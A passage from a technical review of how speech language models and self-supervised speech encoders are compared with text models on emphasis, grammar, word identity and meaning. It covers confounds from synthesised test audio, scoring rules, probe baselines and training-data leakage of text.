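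Speech carries information that text lacks, such as emphasis and the intonation that shows what kind of question "Do you like coffee or tea?" is. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) measured emphasis in recorded audiobook sentences. An automatic method had used pitch, loudness and duration to label each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent. Text models had to predict the label from the sentence, and speech models from the recording.

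Giving every word its most common emphasis label was right 62.0% of the time. The best text model reached 68.8%, and text models of very different sizes scored within about a point of one another and made many of the same mistakes. The best speech model reached 84.7%. When two people read the same text, their labels matched on only 63.8% of words, which means that much of the emphasis depends on the reader and no text model could predict it. The best result came from the encoder of Whisper, which learned from transcribed recordings, so the comparison does not show that speech models learn emphasis without text. The labels also came from the sound, which gives any model with audio input a direct advantage.

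Tests like this one favour speech models. Researchers who want to compare grammar should use contrasts that are present in both speech and text, and report results on other contrasts separately.

### Test sentences read aloud by a synthesiser

Synthesised test sentences lack some of the cues that listeners normally use. To match the released story tests, Higuchi and colleagues synthesised each sentence of their development stories separately and joined them with a tenth of a second of silence. A human reader would use intonation to connect the ending to the rest of the story, and a speech model could in principle learn from that.

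Synthesis can also help the speech model by accident. In some ungrammatical sentences of sBLIMP, the word "WHO" appears in capitals, and the synthesiser spelled it out letter by letter. A model can then give the sentence a lower score because it sounds odd, regardless of what the model knows about grammar. Higuchi and colleagues found this by transcribing the spoken items with Whisper and giving the transcripts to a text model, which scored 66.8% on the original written sentences and 71.0% on the transcripts. Transcribing should only lose information, so the higher score suggests that the recordings contained a cue missing from the written sentences. Higuchi and colleagues think such cues may be why GSLM2 slightly outscored the text model on sBLIMP.

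This check is informative only if the text model's score does not drop on transcripts, because transcription errors can cause a drop that has little to do with the test items. On sWUGGY the text model fell from 79.5% to 70.6% when it read transcripts, partly because Whisper tends to turn invented words into real ones. On tSC it fell from 84.8% to 75.4% because Whisper sometimes transcribed the four opening sentences differently in the two versions of a story. A speech recogniser joined to a text model is therefore a poor substitute for a matched text control that reads the true text.

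A deeper problem is that a speech-only language model gives a probability to one recording, while a text model gives a probability to the sentence. A written sentence has essentially one form, but people can say it in countless ways, and the model will find some of them more probable than others because of the voice, the speed or the microphone. Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal*, argue that this calls into question what sWUGGY and sBLIMP measure. The probability of a sentence $w$ should be the sum over all the recordings $r$ that a listener would transcribe as $w$:

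$$p(w) = \sum_{r \in R(w)} p(r)$$

Nobody can list all these recordings, so Hopton and colleagues estimate the sum. They have a synthesiser with many voices produce 500 versions of the sentence, use a speech recogniser to discard those that came out wrong, and average the rest with a correction:

$$\hat p(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_n \in R(w)]\,\frac{p(r_n)}{q(r_n)}$$

Here $q(r_n)$ is the probability that the synthesiser produces that version. Dividing by it keeps the versions that the synthesiser produces most often from counting too much. (The full method does this word by word.)

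Hopton and colleagues tested how well their estimate of how surprising each word was predicted the size of listeners' pupils, which widen when listening takes more effort. The data covered 162 recorded sentences and 21 people with normal hearing. For all four speech language models they tested, the averaged estimate predicted pupil size better than the estimate from the single recording. The evidence is modest, because neither estimate improved the prediction once the analysis accounted for how far into the sentence each measurement came. They also did not rescore sWUGGY or sBLIMP, so how much averaging would change those scores is unknown.

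If the quirks of a recording are unrelated to grammar, they act as noise and pull the speech model's accuracy towards 50%, which makes it look worse than it is. Using several voices helps, but averaging their results can still understate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model scores the grammatical sentence much higher in three voices and slightly lower in a fourth. Averaging the four results gives 75% on that pair, whereas combining the four scores before choosing a sentence would probably give the right answer. For their French and German tests, Higuchi and colleagues averaged accuracy over six voices, which makes the result steadier but does not remove the pull towards 50%.

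### Turning probabilities into a choice

The scoring rule can change which of two sentences scores higher, even with the same model and recordings. Suppose the grammatical sentence has 100 speech units and a total log-probability of −200, and the ungrammatical one has 90 units and a total of −190. The ungrammatical sentence has the higher total, but the grammatical sentence has the higher average per unit (−2.00 versus −2.11).

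Total scores favour shorter items, so researchers usually average per token, but averaging introduces its own bias. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compares singular verbs that a text model's tokeniser splits into two tokens with plural forms that it leaves whole. After the early stages of training, the two-token verb always had the higher average, whichever form was correct, probably because the second half of a word is easy to predict from the first. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes averaging as replacing the length bias with one that depends on the tokeniser.

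The same problem is harder to control in speech models, because the number of units depends on how the voice speaks each sentence. The University of Wrocław's entry to the 2021 challenge that introduced these tests scored only 53% on sBLIMP. *Information Retrieval for ZeroSpeech 2021* (2021) attributes the low score to unequal lengths within the pairs, which is a reasonable guess.

Higuchi and colleagues used averages for all models on most tests but, following earlier work, used totals for text models on sWUGGY. An invented word like "blick" probably splits into more text tokens than a real one, because a tokeniser builds its longer pieces from strings that are frequent in the training text. The total then favours the real word partly because it is a single piece, so some of the text model's success comes from the tokeniser.

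The choice of scoring rule can change a speech model's results a great deal. GSLM2 has two ways of assigning probabilities. One counts only positions where a stream's unit changes, and the other also counts positions where it repeats. The model trained on 6,000 hours scored 78.9% on tSC with the first rule and 61.7% with the second. On sBLIMP it scored 67.2% and 56.3%. Higuchi and colleagues use the first rule throughout, and it matches how they score their other speech models, which never see repeated units. Still, the 17-point difference on tSC is larger than many of the gaps that researchers want to explain. Trying several rules for the speech model and only one for the text model favours the speech model.

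No single rule removes all these biases. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing a text model's total by the number of bytes in the answer, which does not depend on the tokeniser. Dividing by seconds of audio would be the nearest equivalent for speech. Another option for text is to compare probabilities only from the word where the two sentences diverge. This is harder with sound, because a synthesiser may pronounce even the shared words differently. Researchers can at least choose the rule before they see the test results, report totals and averages for both models, and check whether the correct items are systematically longer or shorter than the incorrect ones.

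A fair comparison also has to use the same test items. *Align-SLM* (2024) describes reporting only the easier part of sWUGGY as standard practice, but Higuchi and colleagues average both parts.

### Probes, probabilities and prompts

Studies of speech encoders mostly use probes, while studies of text models often use sentence probabilities. Comparing their results therefore compares the evaluation methods as much as the models. A probe is trained on labelled examples, whereas a sentence probability requires no labels but reflects everything that makes a sentence likely.

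Li and Kim (2026) emphasise in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* that a sentence with low probability is not necessarily ungrammatical, because word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and general knowledge also affect probability. Instead of using probability, they averaged a text model's vectors for grammatical sentences, subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference as a probe to classify new sentences. They fitted each probe on 1,600 labelled sentences. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of the 25 text models they examined, and also worked on many kinds of grammatical error that were absent from the fitting data.

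The same probabilities can give different results depending on which sentences are compared. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), text models chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs. But across all the sentences pooled together, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most about 75% of the time under the best scoring rule. Unrelated sentences differ in too many ways for their probabilities to indicate grammar reliably, which is the main reason to use minimal pairs.

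Asking a model directly is a third way to measure what it represents, but it often gives an underestimate. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested one text model, Qwen3.8 27B, on emphasis in two ways. A linear probe on its vectors scored 66.7%. When they asked the model for the labels, it scored 58.6%, which rose to 62.0% after they gave it 500 examples.

Higuchi and colleagues also had to ask for answers directly when they tested commercial speech assistants and other large models that give no probabilities for recordings. They played two recordings and told the model to answer A or B. Gemma 4 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, got 97.4% on tSC but only 43.8% on sWUGGY, where guessing would get about 50%. Unusable answers counted as wrong, so a model can score below 50% by failing to follow the instructions. Higuchi and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a controlled comparison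 with GSLM2.

A fair comparison measures the speech model and the text model in the same way. It can use probes on a speech encoder and a text encoder, with the same labels and the same kind of classifier, or it can use probabilities from a speech-only language model and its matched text control.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy for the text model

A text model is useful as a control only if it can do the task. On sSC, the text models trained on audiobook transcripts scored between 52.2% and 54.6%, only a little above chance, and GSLM2 scored between 52.0% and 57.6%. GSLM2 matched the text models and beat them at one size, but the text models had barely learned the task. A test that is too hard makes the gap between speech and text models look smaller than it is, so this tie is almost no evidence about the effect of the medium.

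A test that is too easy has the same effect. Higuchi and colleagues tested three commercial speech assistants, and all three scored above 98% on both story tests, so these tests can no longer rank models of that strength. The paper concludes that larger studies will need harder tests. The text control should score well above chance and well below the ceiling. If it does not, researchers should leave the test out of the comparison and say so.

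Another kind of control is a crude model that should score near chance. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model counting single sounds scored 48.3% on sBLIMP and one counting pairs of sounds scored 50.2%. A speech model that does clearly better than both must be using more than the frequencies of sounds and sound pairs.

### Text that gets into speech-only training and testing

Text can influence the results even when a speech model is tested only on speech. The most obvious way is by starting from a text model's weights. Training on speech and text together can also have effects that are hard to see from outside the model. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) examined models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text. It looked at which words the models' inner layers made most probable as they processed speech, and found that several models were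 in effect transcribing the speech and predicting the next word as text. The effect varied between models and did not appear in one with random weights. Such a model's good score on a spoken grammar test may mostly reflect grammar it learned from text.

Other routes are subtler, and speech recognisers are involved in several of them.

- **Transcripts for the text control.** Nobody has typed up 6 million hours of conversation, so Higuchi and colleagues used machine transcripts to train their text models at that scale. A recogniser that learned from text tends to write fluent, standard sentences, and it may tidy up slips that the speech model hears. On audiobooks this made little difference, as text models trained on machine transcripts scored 81.2% on sWUGGY against 79.5% with the true text, and were within half a point on sBLIMP and tSC. Conversation is harder to transcribe, so the effect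 may be larger there. Human transcripts of a sample would help to measure it.
- **Filtering the audio.** Ramapuram and colleagues used Whisper to estimate how much of each recording was English, and kept recordings longer than five minutes that were at least 99% English. This left 7 million hours. The model gets no words this way, but the filter may remove the accents, mixed languages and noisy rooms that a recogniser handles badly, leaving easier material than an unfiltered collection.
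- **Synthetic training speech.** When a synthesiser reads web pages aloud, the model trained on the result hears sentences that people wrote, in voices that a system learned to produce from paired speech and text. Training on this is still training on sound, but it is closer to reading than to overhearing people talk.
- **Choosing the encoder layer.** Higuchi and colleagues picked the layers for their speech units by accuracy on development versions of sWUGGY, sBLIMP and tSC. Those items come from written text and include the right answers. The items differ from the test items, so this is ordinary tuning and no kind of cheating, but it tilts the speech model towards these particular tests.

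It is hard to choose the layer without using any text. Higuchi and colleagues guided the encoder's design with tests of whether it can tell apart short sequences of sounds or match recordings of the same word, and both kinds of test need transcripts aligned with the audio for their labels. Researchers could instead choose the layer on one set of tests and report results on tests of another kind. LongTail-Swap partly serves this purpose for GSLM2, since it was not used to choose the layers. It is also the test on which GSLM2 falls furthest behind the text model.

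## Whether speech encoders represent words and grammar or only sound

Most of the evidence about speech encoders comes from probes, and a probe that labels "cat" as a noun may be relying on the sounds /kæt/ alone. If so, it would do just as well on vectors made from a pronouncing dictionary, which contains no rules of grammar.

To show that an encoder has learned more than sound, researchers have to rule out sound as the reason a probe succeeds. For words, they have subtracted the sound information from the encoder's vectors. For grammar, they compare the encoder with baselines that contain only a sentence's words or only their order.

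### Subtracting the sounds and looking for the word

The subtraction method is called residualisation. Huo and Dunbar applied it in September 2026 to the smaller versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which have 12 transformer layers each. They ran LibriSpeech recordings through the encoders and labelled every 20-millisecond frame with its phoneme and its word, out of 8,217 words. Then, for each layer, they fitted a linear map that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme label alone, and subtracted the prediction:

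$$r_t = x_t - W e(p_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at frame $t$, $p_t$ is the phoneme at that frame, and $e(p_t)$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that phoneme's place. The fitted $W$ contains very nearly the average vector for each phoneme, so the residual $r_t$ is what remains of $x_t$ after subtracting that average. They then trained a linear probe to identify the word from a single residual.

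Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the average vector for /æ/ was (2.0, 1.0). If the /æ/ in one recording of "cat" had the vector (2.3, 0.8) and the /æ/ in one of "bad" had (1.8, 1.3), subtracting the average would leave residuals of (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.3). This removes the part that every /æ/ shares but keeps the difference between the two words.

That difference might come only from the neighbouring sounds. An encoder reads the whole recording, so its vector for the /æ/ in "cat" can also encode the /k/ before it and the /t/ after it. Huo and Dunbar therefore repeated the subtraction with averages for pairs of adjacent sounds (diphones) and for runs of three (triphones). With triphones, an /æ/ between /k/ and /t/ has its own average.

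On the original vectors, the probe identified few words from the output of the filters that come before the transformer. Accuracy rose steeply through the transformer layers and peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting phonemes did not change this pattern, and subtracting diphones had a slightly larger effect, mostly in the early layers. Subtracting triphones greatly reduced accuracy in most layers. Even in the best layers, it caused a large drop for words of three to six sounds, but the probe still did much better than guessing. Always choosing the most common word of the right length would be correct 14.9% of the time for words of three sounds and 0.4% for words of four.

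To check the method, the researchers also trained a probe to identify the phoneme after the phoneme subtraction. If the subtraction worked perfectly, accuracy should fall to about 11.6%, the share of the most common phoneme.

| Layer | Phoneme accuracy before | Phoneme accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, filter output | 46% | 78% |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | 86% | 28% |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 7 | 84% | 27% |
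| wav2vec 2.0, layer 11 | 74% | 60% |

In the layers that matter most, the subtraction removed most but not all of the phoneme information. In HuBERT's filter output, it made the phoneme easier to read. This can happen because the amount subtracted depends on the true label, so the subtraction can add information about the label to the residual. The same could happen with triphones, so the most useful baseline is a probe that reads the triphone perfectly and always chooses the most common word containing it. That probe would be right 50.3% of the time. The probe in the best layers did better, so leftover triphone information cannot explain its success.

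Huo and Dunbar point out that training does not obviously require an encoder to represent words or grammar, because a stretch of audio hidden from HuBERT during training covers only about three sounds. An encoder could have reduced its loss by learning only which sounds tend to occur close together.

However, the subtraction stops at three sounds, because longer runs are too rare for reliable averages. An encoder whose vectors recorded all seven or so sounds of "elephant" would pass this test without representing "elephant" as a word in any further sense. The researchers call this explanation of the result "both possible and plausible". They also say that the experiment does not show whether the vectors contain any grammar or meaning.

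The other uncertainty is whether the probe's training and test data were properly separated. They used five-fold cross-validation on single frames, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, but do not specify whether frames from one utterance of a word could fall on both sides of the split. Adjacent frames are very similar, so if this happened, the probe could partly have recognised particular recordings, and the accuracy figures would be too high. The difference could be sizeable because the list contains thousands of rare words.

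A second experiment avoids that problem because it doesn't train a word probe. Huo and Dunbar used an existing procedure that looks for word boundaries in HuBERT's vectors and clusters the segments into hypothetical words. They scored the clusters from 0 to 1 by how much the sounds of two segments in the same cluster differ, so lower is better. Subtracting phonemes from layer 9 improved the score from 0.508 to 0.463, and other settings of the procedure gave improvements too. Subtracting triphones made it worse (0.556). The improvements support the idea that the vectors hold word information that the phoneme information partly obscures. But the effect is small and the procedure works poorly, scoring only about 0.17 out of 1 for segmenting words correctly.

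### Word endings that look like grammar

English adds the same ending to most plural nouns ("daughters") and to verbs after "he" or "she" ("owns"). It is pronounced [z] in "dogs", [s] in "cats" and [ɪz] in "dishes", depending on the sound before it. An encoder that has learned some grammar might represent the plural and verb endings differently even when they sound the same.

In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) used analogies to test whether wav2vec 2.0 represents grammatical endings. They subtracted the vector for "shirt" from the vector for "shirts", added the vector for "cheese", and ranked 334,008 recorded words by how close they were to the result. If the encoder represents the plural ending consistently, "cheeses" should rank near the top. With unrelated word pairs, the right answer ranked 94,306th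 on average. With the real analogies, it ranked far closer to the top at every layer, for 753 nouns and 52 verbs.

They then mixed the noun and verb endings, using "daughter" and "daughters" to get from "own" to "owns". This should fail if the encoder represents the plural as a grammatical category, but it worked nearly as well as staying within nouns or within verbs. With the encoder's own vectors, switching between noun and verb lowered the correct word's rank by about 35 places. They also trained a linear map to pull recordings of the same word together and push different words apart, and with the resulting vectors the switch lowered the rank by only 7 places. The mapped vectors also handled pairs like "beside" and "besides", where the ending isn't an inflection. Given "bay", they ranked "bays" above "base", because [z] is the regular ending after a vowel sound.

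So the encoder has learned a regular pattern, mostly of sound, that runs through thousands of English words. This is more than a list of word forms but less than a grammatical category. The 35-place drop suggests that the encoder's own vectors contain some information about nouns and verbs. The source of this information is unclear, but it could be the surrounding words or slight differences in how people pronounce the two endings.

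### Sentence structure beyond a list of words

There is some reason to expect an encoder to learn syntax. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example sentence in which the singular noun "book" comes between the plural subject "authors" and its verb "are". When training hides the sound of "are", the encoder can fill the gap better if its vectors record that the subject is "authors" and not "book".

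Their study was an early attempt to look for syntax in speech encoders with proper baselines. One probe predicted how deeply a sentence nests phrases inside other phrases. For example, "the dogs that chased the cat bark" has more nesting than "dogs bark". Another probe predicted how much structure two sentences share, after the researchers had removed the words from the structures. The inputs were an encoder's vectors, averaged over the whole sentence.

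Longer sentences tend to have deeper structures, so the first baseline was the number of words. The second was a "bag of words", which lists the words in a sentence without their order. It can do quite well because a sentence that contains "because" or "which" probably has one clause inside another. Shen and colleagues used the text model BERT as an upper reference point.

The middle and later layers of the speech encoders predicted nesting depth best, and they beat the bag of words once the researchers added the word count to the vectors. BERT was stronger and more consistent across layers. On shared structure, the middle layers of the speech encoders came close to the text models, but the best of them was a large wav2vec 2.0 that was further trained on transcribed speech. From the comparison with the bag of words, Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the syntax they found was tied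 to the words themselves. An encoder with good word representations and no syntax would do fairly well on both probes.

Shen and colleagues also contradicted Singla, Shah and colleagues, who had reported that speech encoders represent most linguistic features more strongly than BERT does. Shen and colleagues suspect that the earlier team scored its probes on the same data it had used to train them.

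### The structural probe

A more demanding method is to try to recover the links between individual words. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which each word attaches to the word it depends on. In "The dogs near the river bark", "dogs" attaches to "bark" as its subject, and "river" attaches to "dogs". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "river" and "bark" are two links apart although they are adjacent in the sentence, while "dogs" and "bark" are one link apart with three words between them.

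John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed the structural probe for text models in 2019. It is a single matrix $B$, trained so that distances between transformed word vectors match distances in the tree:

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B \sum_{S} \frac{1}{|S|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_{ij} - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\right|$$

The outer sum runs over training sentences $S$, $|S|$ is the number of words in the sentence, $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, and $h_i$ is the model's vector for word $i$. For a speech encoder, $h_i$ is the average of the model's vectors over the frames in which the speaker says the word. On a new sentence, researchers compute the distance between every pair of words, find the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance, and calculate the share of these links that are in the correct tree.

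A probe can score well without detecting any syntax, because most words attach to a word nearby. Linking every word to the next one gets two of the five links right in the example sentence, and all of them right in "Dogs eat meat". Vectors for words spoken close together are often similar for reasons unrelated to grammar, so a study of speech needs to show that the probe's trees are more accurate than those made by linking neighbouring words.

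### Dutch encoders, and grammar that comes last

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, using six encoders that they trained on the same 831 hours of Dutch, including conversations, interviews, news and audiobooks. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models, two were HuBERT models at the first stage of training (with labels from acoustic measurements), and two were HuBERT models at the second stage (with labels from the first-stage model's vectors). The models in each pair started from different random weights. The baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sound without speech.

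They tested the encoders on nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax. For syntax, they applied the structural probe to 2,406 sentences from audiobooks read by one man. In every speech-trained model, the probe's trees eventually matched the correct trees better than they matched a chain linking each word to the next. In the model trained on environmental sound, the probe's trees matched the chain better. This is good evidence that the speech-trained encoders represent something about sentence structure besides which words are close together.

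They repeated the tests on copies of each model saved every 1,000 training steps. Most linguistic measures rose above the environmental-sound baseline after about 10,000 steps. Part of speech did so after about 25,000 and tree structure after about 50,000. When they continued training from 100,000 to 200,000 steps, only the tree score consistently improved.

Syntax may appear late in training because an encoder must be able to tell words apart before it can learn how they combine. De Heer Kloots and colleagues consider another explanation, that encoders start to use any kind of context beyond the current word only late in training. They say that deciding between the two would require an experiment that interferes with training, for example by suppressing information about word forms and measuring whether syntax still appears.

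HuBERT's second-stage models learned to predict labels derived from the sixth layer of the first-stage models. That layer did no better on part of speech or tree structure than the environmental-sound baseline, yet the second-stage models scored higher than the first-stage models on every linguistic measure. The labels can't have supplied much syntax, so the second-stage models must have learned most of their syntax by filling gaps in speech.

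The study's reference trees came from an automatic parser that, according to its documentation, attaches about 88% of words correctly. The parser's errors probably lower the scores of all the encoders. The study also didn't test whether the encoder needs training on Dutch or whether training on any language would be enough.

### How close the trees come to those of text models

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, comparing speech encoders directly with text models. They used a synthesiser to read aloud English web sentences that linguists had annotated with syntax trees. A wav2vec 2.0 model with 94 million parameters scored 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the text model Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and 0.82 for Llama 2 (13 billion).

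These numbers are correlations, not shares of correct links. Orhan and colleagues measured how well the ranking of distances between words in the probe's space agrees with the ranking in the tree, where 1 is perfect agreement. A chain linking each word to the next also scores fairly well, since words far apart in a sentence tend to be far apart in the tree. Encoders trained on French, music or environmental sounds got relatively high scores for this reason. Because models without any English syntax can reach the lower part of the scale, the difference of 0.05 between speech and text is more significant than it looks.

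The control for word order gave a clearer result. The trees from the French, music and environmental-sound encoders matched a chain linking each word to the next about as well as they matched the true trees. The trees from encoders trained on English matched the true trees better than the chain. The French result matters most because it also makes it less likely that intonation alone explains the difference. A probe could guess the structure from the pauses that speakers and good synthesisers leave between phrases, but an encoder trained on French can register those pauses too.

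The comparison with text models may underestimate the speech encoder. Orhan and colleagues had to locate each word in the audio automatically, and a less accurate alignment tool gave lower scores, so they conclude that their figures are a lower bound. The size of the text models probably didn't decide the outcome, because their syntax scores levelled off at fairly small sizes.

### Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones

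He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, tested whether speech encoders represent grammaticality. They synthesised speech for 116,300 minimal pairs, 67,000 from BLiMP, a written test of English grammar, and the rest from a test of knowledge about everyday things. They averaged an encoder's vectors over each sentence and trained a linear classifier to label the sentence as acceptable or unacceptable.

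The encoders trained without transcripts (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM) scored above 90% on syntax and 80–90% on word forms such as verb agreement, but around 60% on pairs like "A kettle is used for boiling" and "A hammer is used for boiling". They matched or beat the encoders of speech recognisers at every level, although those had learned from text. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence that rich grammatical knowledge can arise from sound alone.

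The high scores probably come partly from cues other than grammar. One of the syntax examples contrasts "Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve" with the same sentence containing "who" instead of "that". If all the pairs in a task follow this pattern, the classifier only needs to detect "who". Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because the held-out pairs come from the same templates. In the agreement example, "The hospitals appreciates Claire", no single word is wrong, so the classifier has to combine the subject with the verb. The kettle example also depends on a combination of two words. The scores are roughly in the order we would expect if detecting a single word explained part of the success.

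Encoders with random, untrained weights also scored above chance on syntax, which suggests that the audio itself contains cues. He and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the trained encoder's accuracy by

$$1 + \frac{0.5 - \text{Acc}_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}.$$

An encoder that scores 92% after training and 60% before it would get an adjusted score of 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74. The adjustment penalises cues that an untrained encoder can already pick up, but an encoder that had learned to recognise words and nothing about grammar would still pass.

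Li and Kim used a better design for text models. They fitted their probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, tested it on all of BLiMP, and counted how often it gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher score. A probe fitted this way can't succeed by learning that "who" is the wrong word in one template. The same design would work for speech encoders.

The comparison with speech recognisers is also imperfect. He and colleagues tested only the recognisers' encoders, and much of a recogniser's grammar may be in its decoder, the part that writes the transcript. The recognisers also differ from the other encoders in architecture and training recordings. Shen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by testing the same wav2vec 2.0 architecture before and after further training on transcripts, and found that this training improved its scores for sentence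 structure. So text probably helps an encoder to represent syntax, even if some encoders trained without it outscore some recognisers.

A result from He and colleagues fits well with the evidence about words. They located the word that makes each sentence grammatical or ungrammatical and probed the encoder's vectors at different times around it. For the encoders trained without transcripts, accuracy on syntax was highest 500 to 600 milliseconds before the word began, or eight or nine sounds earlier at about 65 milliseconds per sound. He and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't prediction, because these encoders can use later sound as well as earlier sound. The result does suggest that a vector for one moment can reflect speech well beyond the three sounds that Huo and Dunbar could subtract. However, the synthesiser might have pronounced the preceding words slightly differently in the grammatical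 and ungrammatical versions, which would produce a similar result.

### Whether a good probe score means good grammar

Everything so far concerns what researchers can extract from an encoder's vectors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 text models and found that a model whose vectors yield better trees does not necessarily have better grammar.

Researchers trained the structural probe and two other syntactic probes on each model, then measured how well each probe recovered the syntax trees of BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They also measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. If probes reveal grammar that a model can use, models whose trees are recovered more accurately should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability more often.

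Structural probe scores were almost unrelated to BLiMP scores. A model whose structural probe scored 10 points higher did only about 1.3 points better on BLiMP, and this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The probe score explained about 5% of the differences in BLiMP scores between models. The score of the probe that predicts which word each word attaches to explained none of them.

When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 areas of grammar separately, the structural probe predicted accuracy in only one, the agreement of words like "himself" with the person they refer to. They are cautious even about that result, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between word meanings, not syntax, also predicted performance in one area, irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

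They also checked individual sentences. For subject–verb agreement, the critical link is between the subject and the verb, and a model that represents this link should choose the right verb more easily. In three of the four difficult sets of sentences they examined, the probe found the critical link but the model got the pair wrong, or the reverse, in 40–60% of cases for most models, about as often as two independent coin tosses would differ.

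These results don't rule out that models use the trees in their vectors. All 32 were competent text models, and a relationship that is obvious between an untrained network and a good one can disappear among good ones. Agarwal and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to change the vectors and see what happened to the model's choices. The tree measure may also be too broad, because a model can get most links in a sentence right and still miss the one that matters.

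Probe scores are weak evidence for the popular view that speech encoders have nearly caught up with text models on grammar. The scores were 0.76 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.81 for Pythia, but Agarwal and colleagues learned almost nothing about models' abilities from comparing their probe scores, even when all the models read text. Orhan and colleagues recognise this limit and say that their conclusions concern representation. Comparisons with controls still support the narrower claim that encoders trained on English or Dutch speech represent some syntax that other encoders don't, whatever the models can do with it.

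Speech adds another gap between what a model represents and what it can do. A text model's probabilities come from the same network that researchers probe, whereas a speech-only language model usually receives only units made by clustering the encoder's vectors. Orhan and colleagues' syntactic probe selects the 200 directions most useful for syntax out of the 768 in wav2vec 2.0's vectors. Clustering treats all directions alike, so the ones that vary most will dominate, and those may reflect sound more than syntax. Much of the tree information could be lost at this step, though a language model could also learn the grammar again from sequences of units. So neither a good nor a poor probe score for an encoder shows whether a language model built on it will prefer "dogs eat meat" to "dogs eats meat".

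## Whether speech encoders represent meaning

An encoder could represent English words and much of English grammar without representing that "puppy" is closer in meaning to "dog" than "piano" is. Researchers have looked for information about meaning in the distances between an encoder's vectors, in its scores on tasks that seem to need understanding, and in how well it predicts the brain activity of people listening to stories. The results are often hard to interpret because the encoder may only need to identify the words, while a classifier, a text model or a brain recording elsewhere in the experiment can provide their meanings.

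### Words that sound alike and words that mean the same

Choi and colleagues found in 2024 that speech encoders place "dog" closer to "dig" than to "puppy". They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by shared sense, and used a pronouncing dictionary to find near-homophones. Two words counted as near-homophones if changing at most 40% of the sounds in the longer one turned it into the other, as with "bread" and "braids". They measured the cosine similarity between the encoders' vectors for recordings of the words, then subtracted the average for random pairs because almost all the vectors in these networks point in similar directions.

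The test makes it harder to detect meaning than sound. One WordNet group contains "learn", "study", "read" and "take", so "study" and "take" count as synonyms, presumably because people can study a subject or take it. For most comparisons, Choi and colleagues cut each word out of its recording before the encoder processed it, so the encoder didn't have the rest of the sentence to indicate the word's sense. Few listeners who heard "take" on its own would think of studying. Choi and colleagues also did not run a text model on the same pairs, so it is hard to know how close the synonyms ought to be.

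One of their results suggests that even the modest closeness of synonyms comes partly from similar sound. They paired English words with words from six other languages and found that translations were closer together than random pairs, even in WavLM, which was trained only on English. They suggest that the encoders may have limited translation abilities, but shared vocabulary is a likelier explanation. The English word "problem" is "problem" in Polish and "problema" in Spanish, and WavLM can't have learned what Polish words mean from English recordings.

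Huo and Dunbar worry that irrelevant dimensions "drown out" the ones that hold meaning, and the effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of a vector's 100 numbers depend on a word's sound and 5 on its meaning, all on the same scale. If "dog" and "puppy" agree on the 5 and are unrelated on the 95, their similarity is about 0.05. If "dog" and "dig" agree on 60 of the 95 and are unrelated on the rest, their similarity is about 0.60. Judged by similarity, the vectors would seem to encode mostly sound, but a linear map could still extract the meaning perfectly.

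Ersoy and colleagues' comparison of HuBERT with BERT has the same weakness, because it relies on k-means, which also uses distances over all dimensions. They sorted the word vectors at each layer into 600 clusters. A cluster matched a linguistic category, such as "noun" or a category of meaning, if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. Each layer's score was the average of the share of clusters that matched at least one category and the share of categories that at least one cluster matched.

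A cluster can also pass this test because its words sound alike. If HuBERT grouped words ending in "-tion" by their shared final sounds, nearly all of them would be nouns, and the cluster would count as grammatical. So the method can miss meaning that is present and also count groups based on sound as categories the encoder has learned.

The linguistic categories emerged late in HuBERT. They also emerged late in SpeechT5 when it was processing speech, even though it trained on speech and text together. The delay therefore seems to come from starting with sound rather than from the lack of text.

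### Tasks that a list of words can solve

Performance on a task seems like better evidence than distances, but only if the task requires meaning. Fluent Speech Commands is a set of about 30,000 recordings to sort into 31 intents, such as a request to change the language. A classifier trained on a frozen encoder's vectors sorts over 99% of them correctly. Choi and colleagues compared the encoders with a decision tree trained only on word counts, which scored 100% on both the original test set and a version in which the training and test recordings had no speakers in common. A perfect score on either version is therefore not evidence that an encoder represents meaning.

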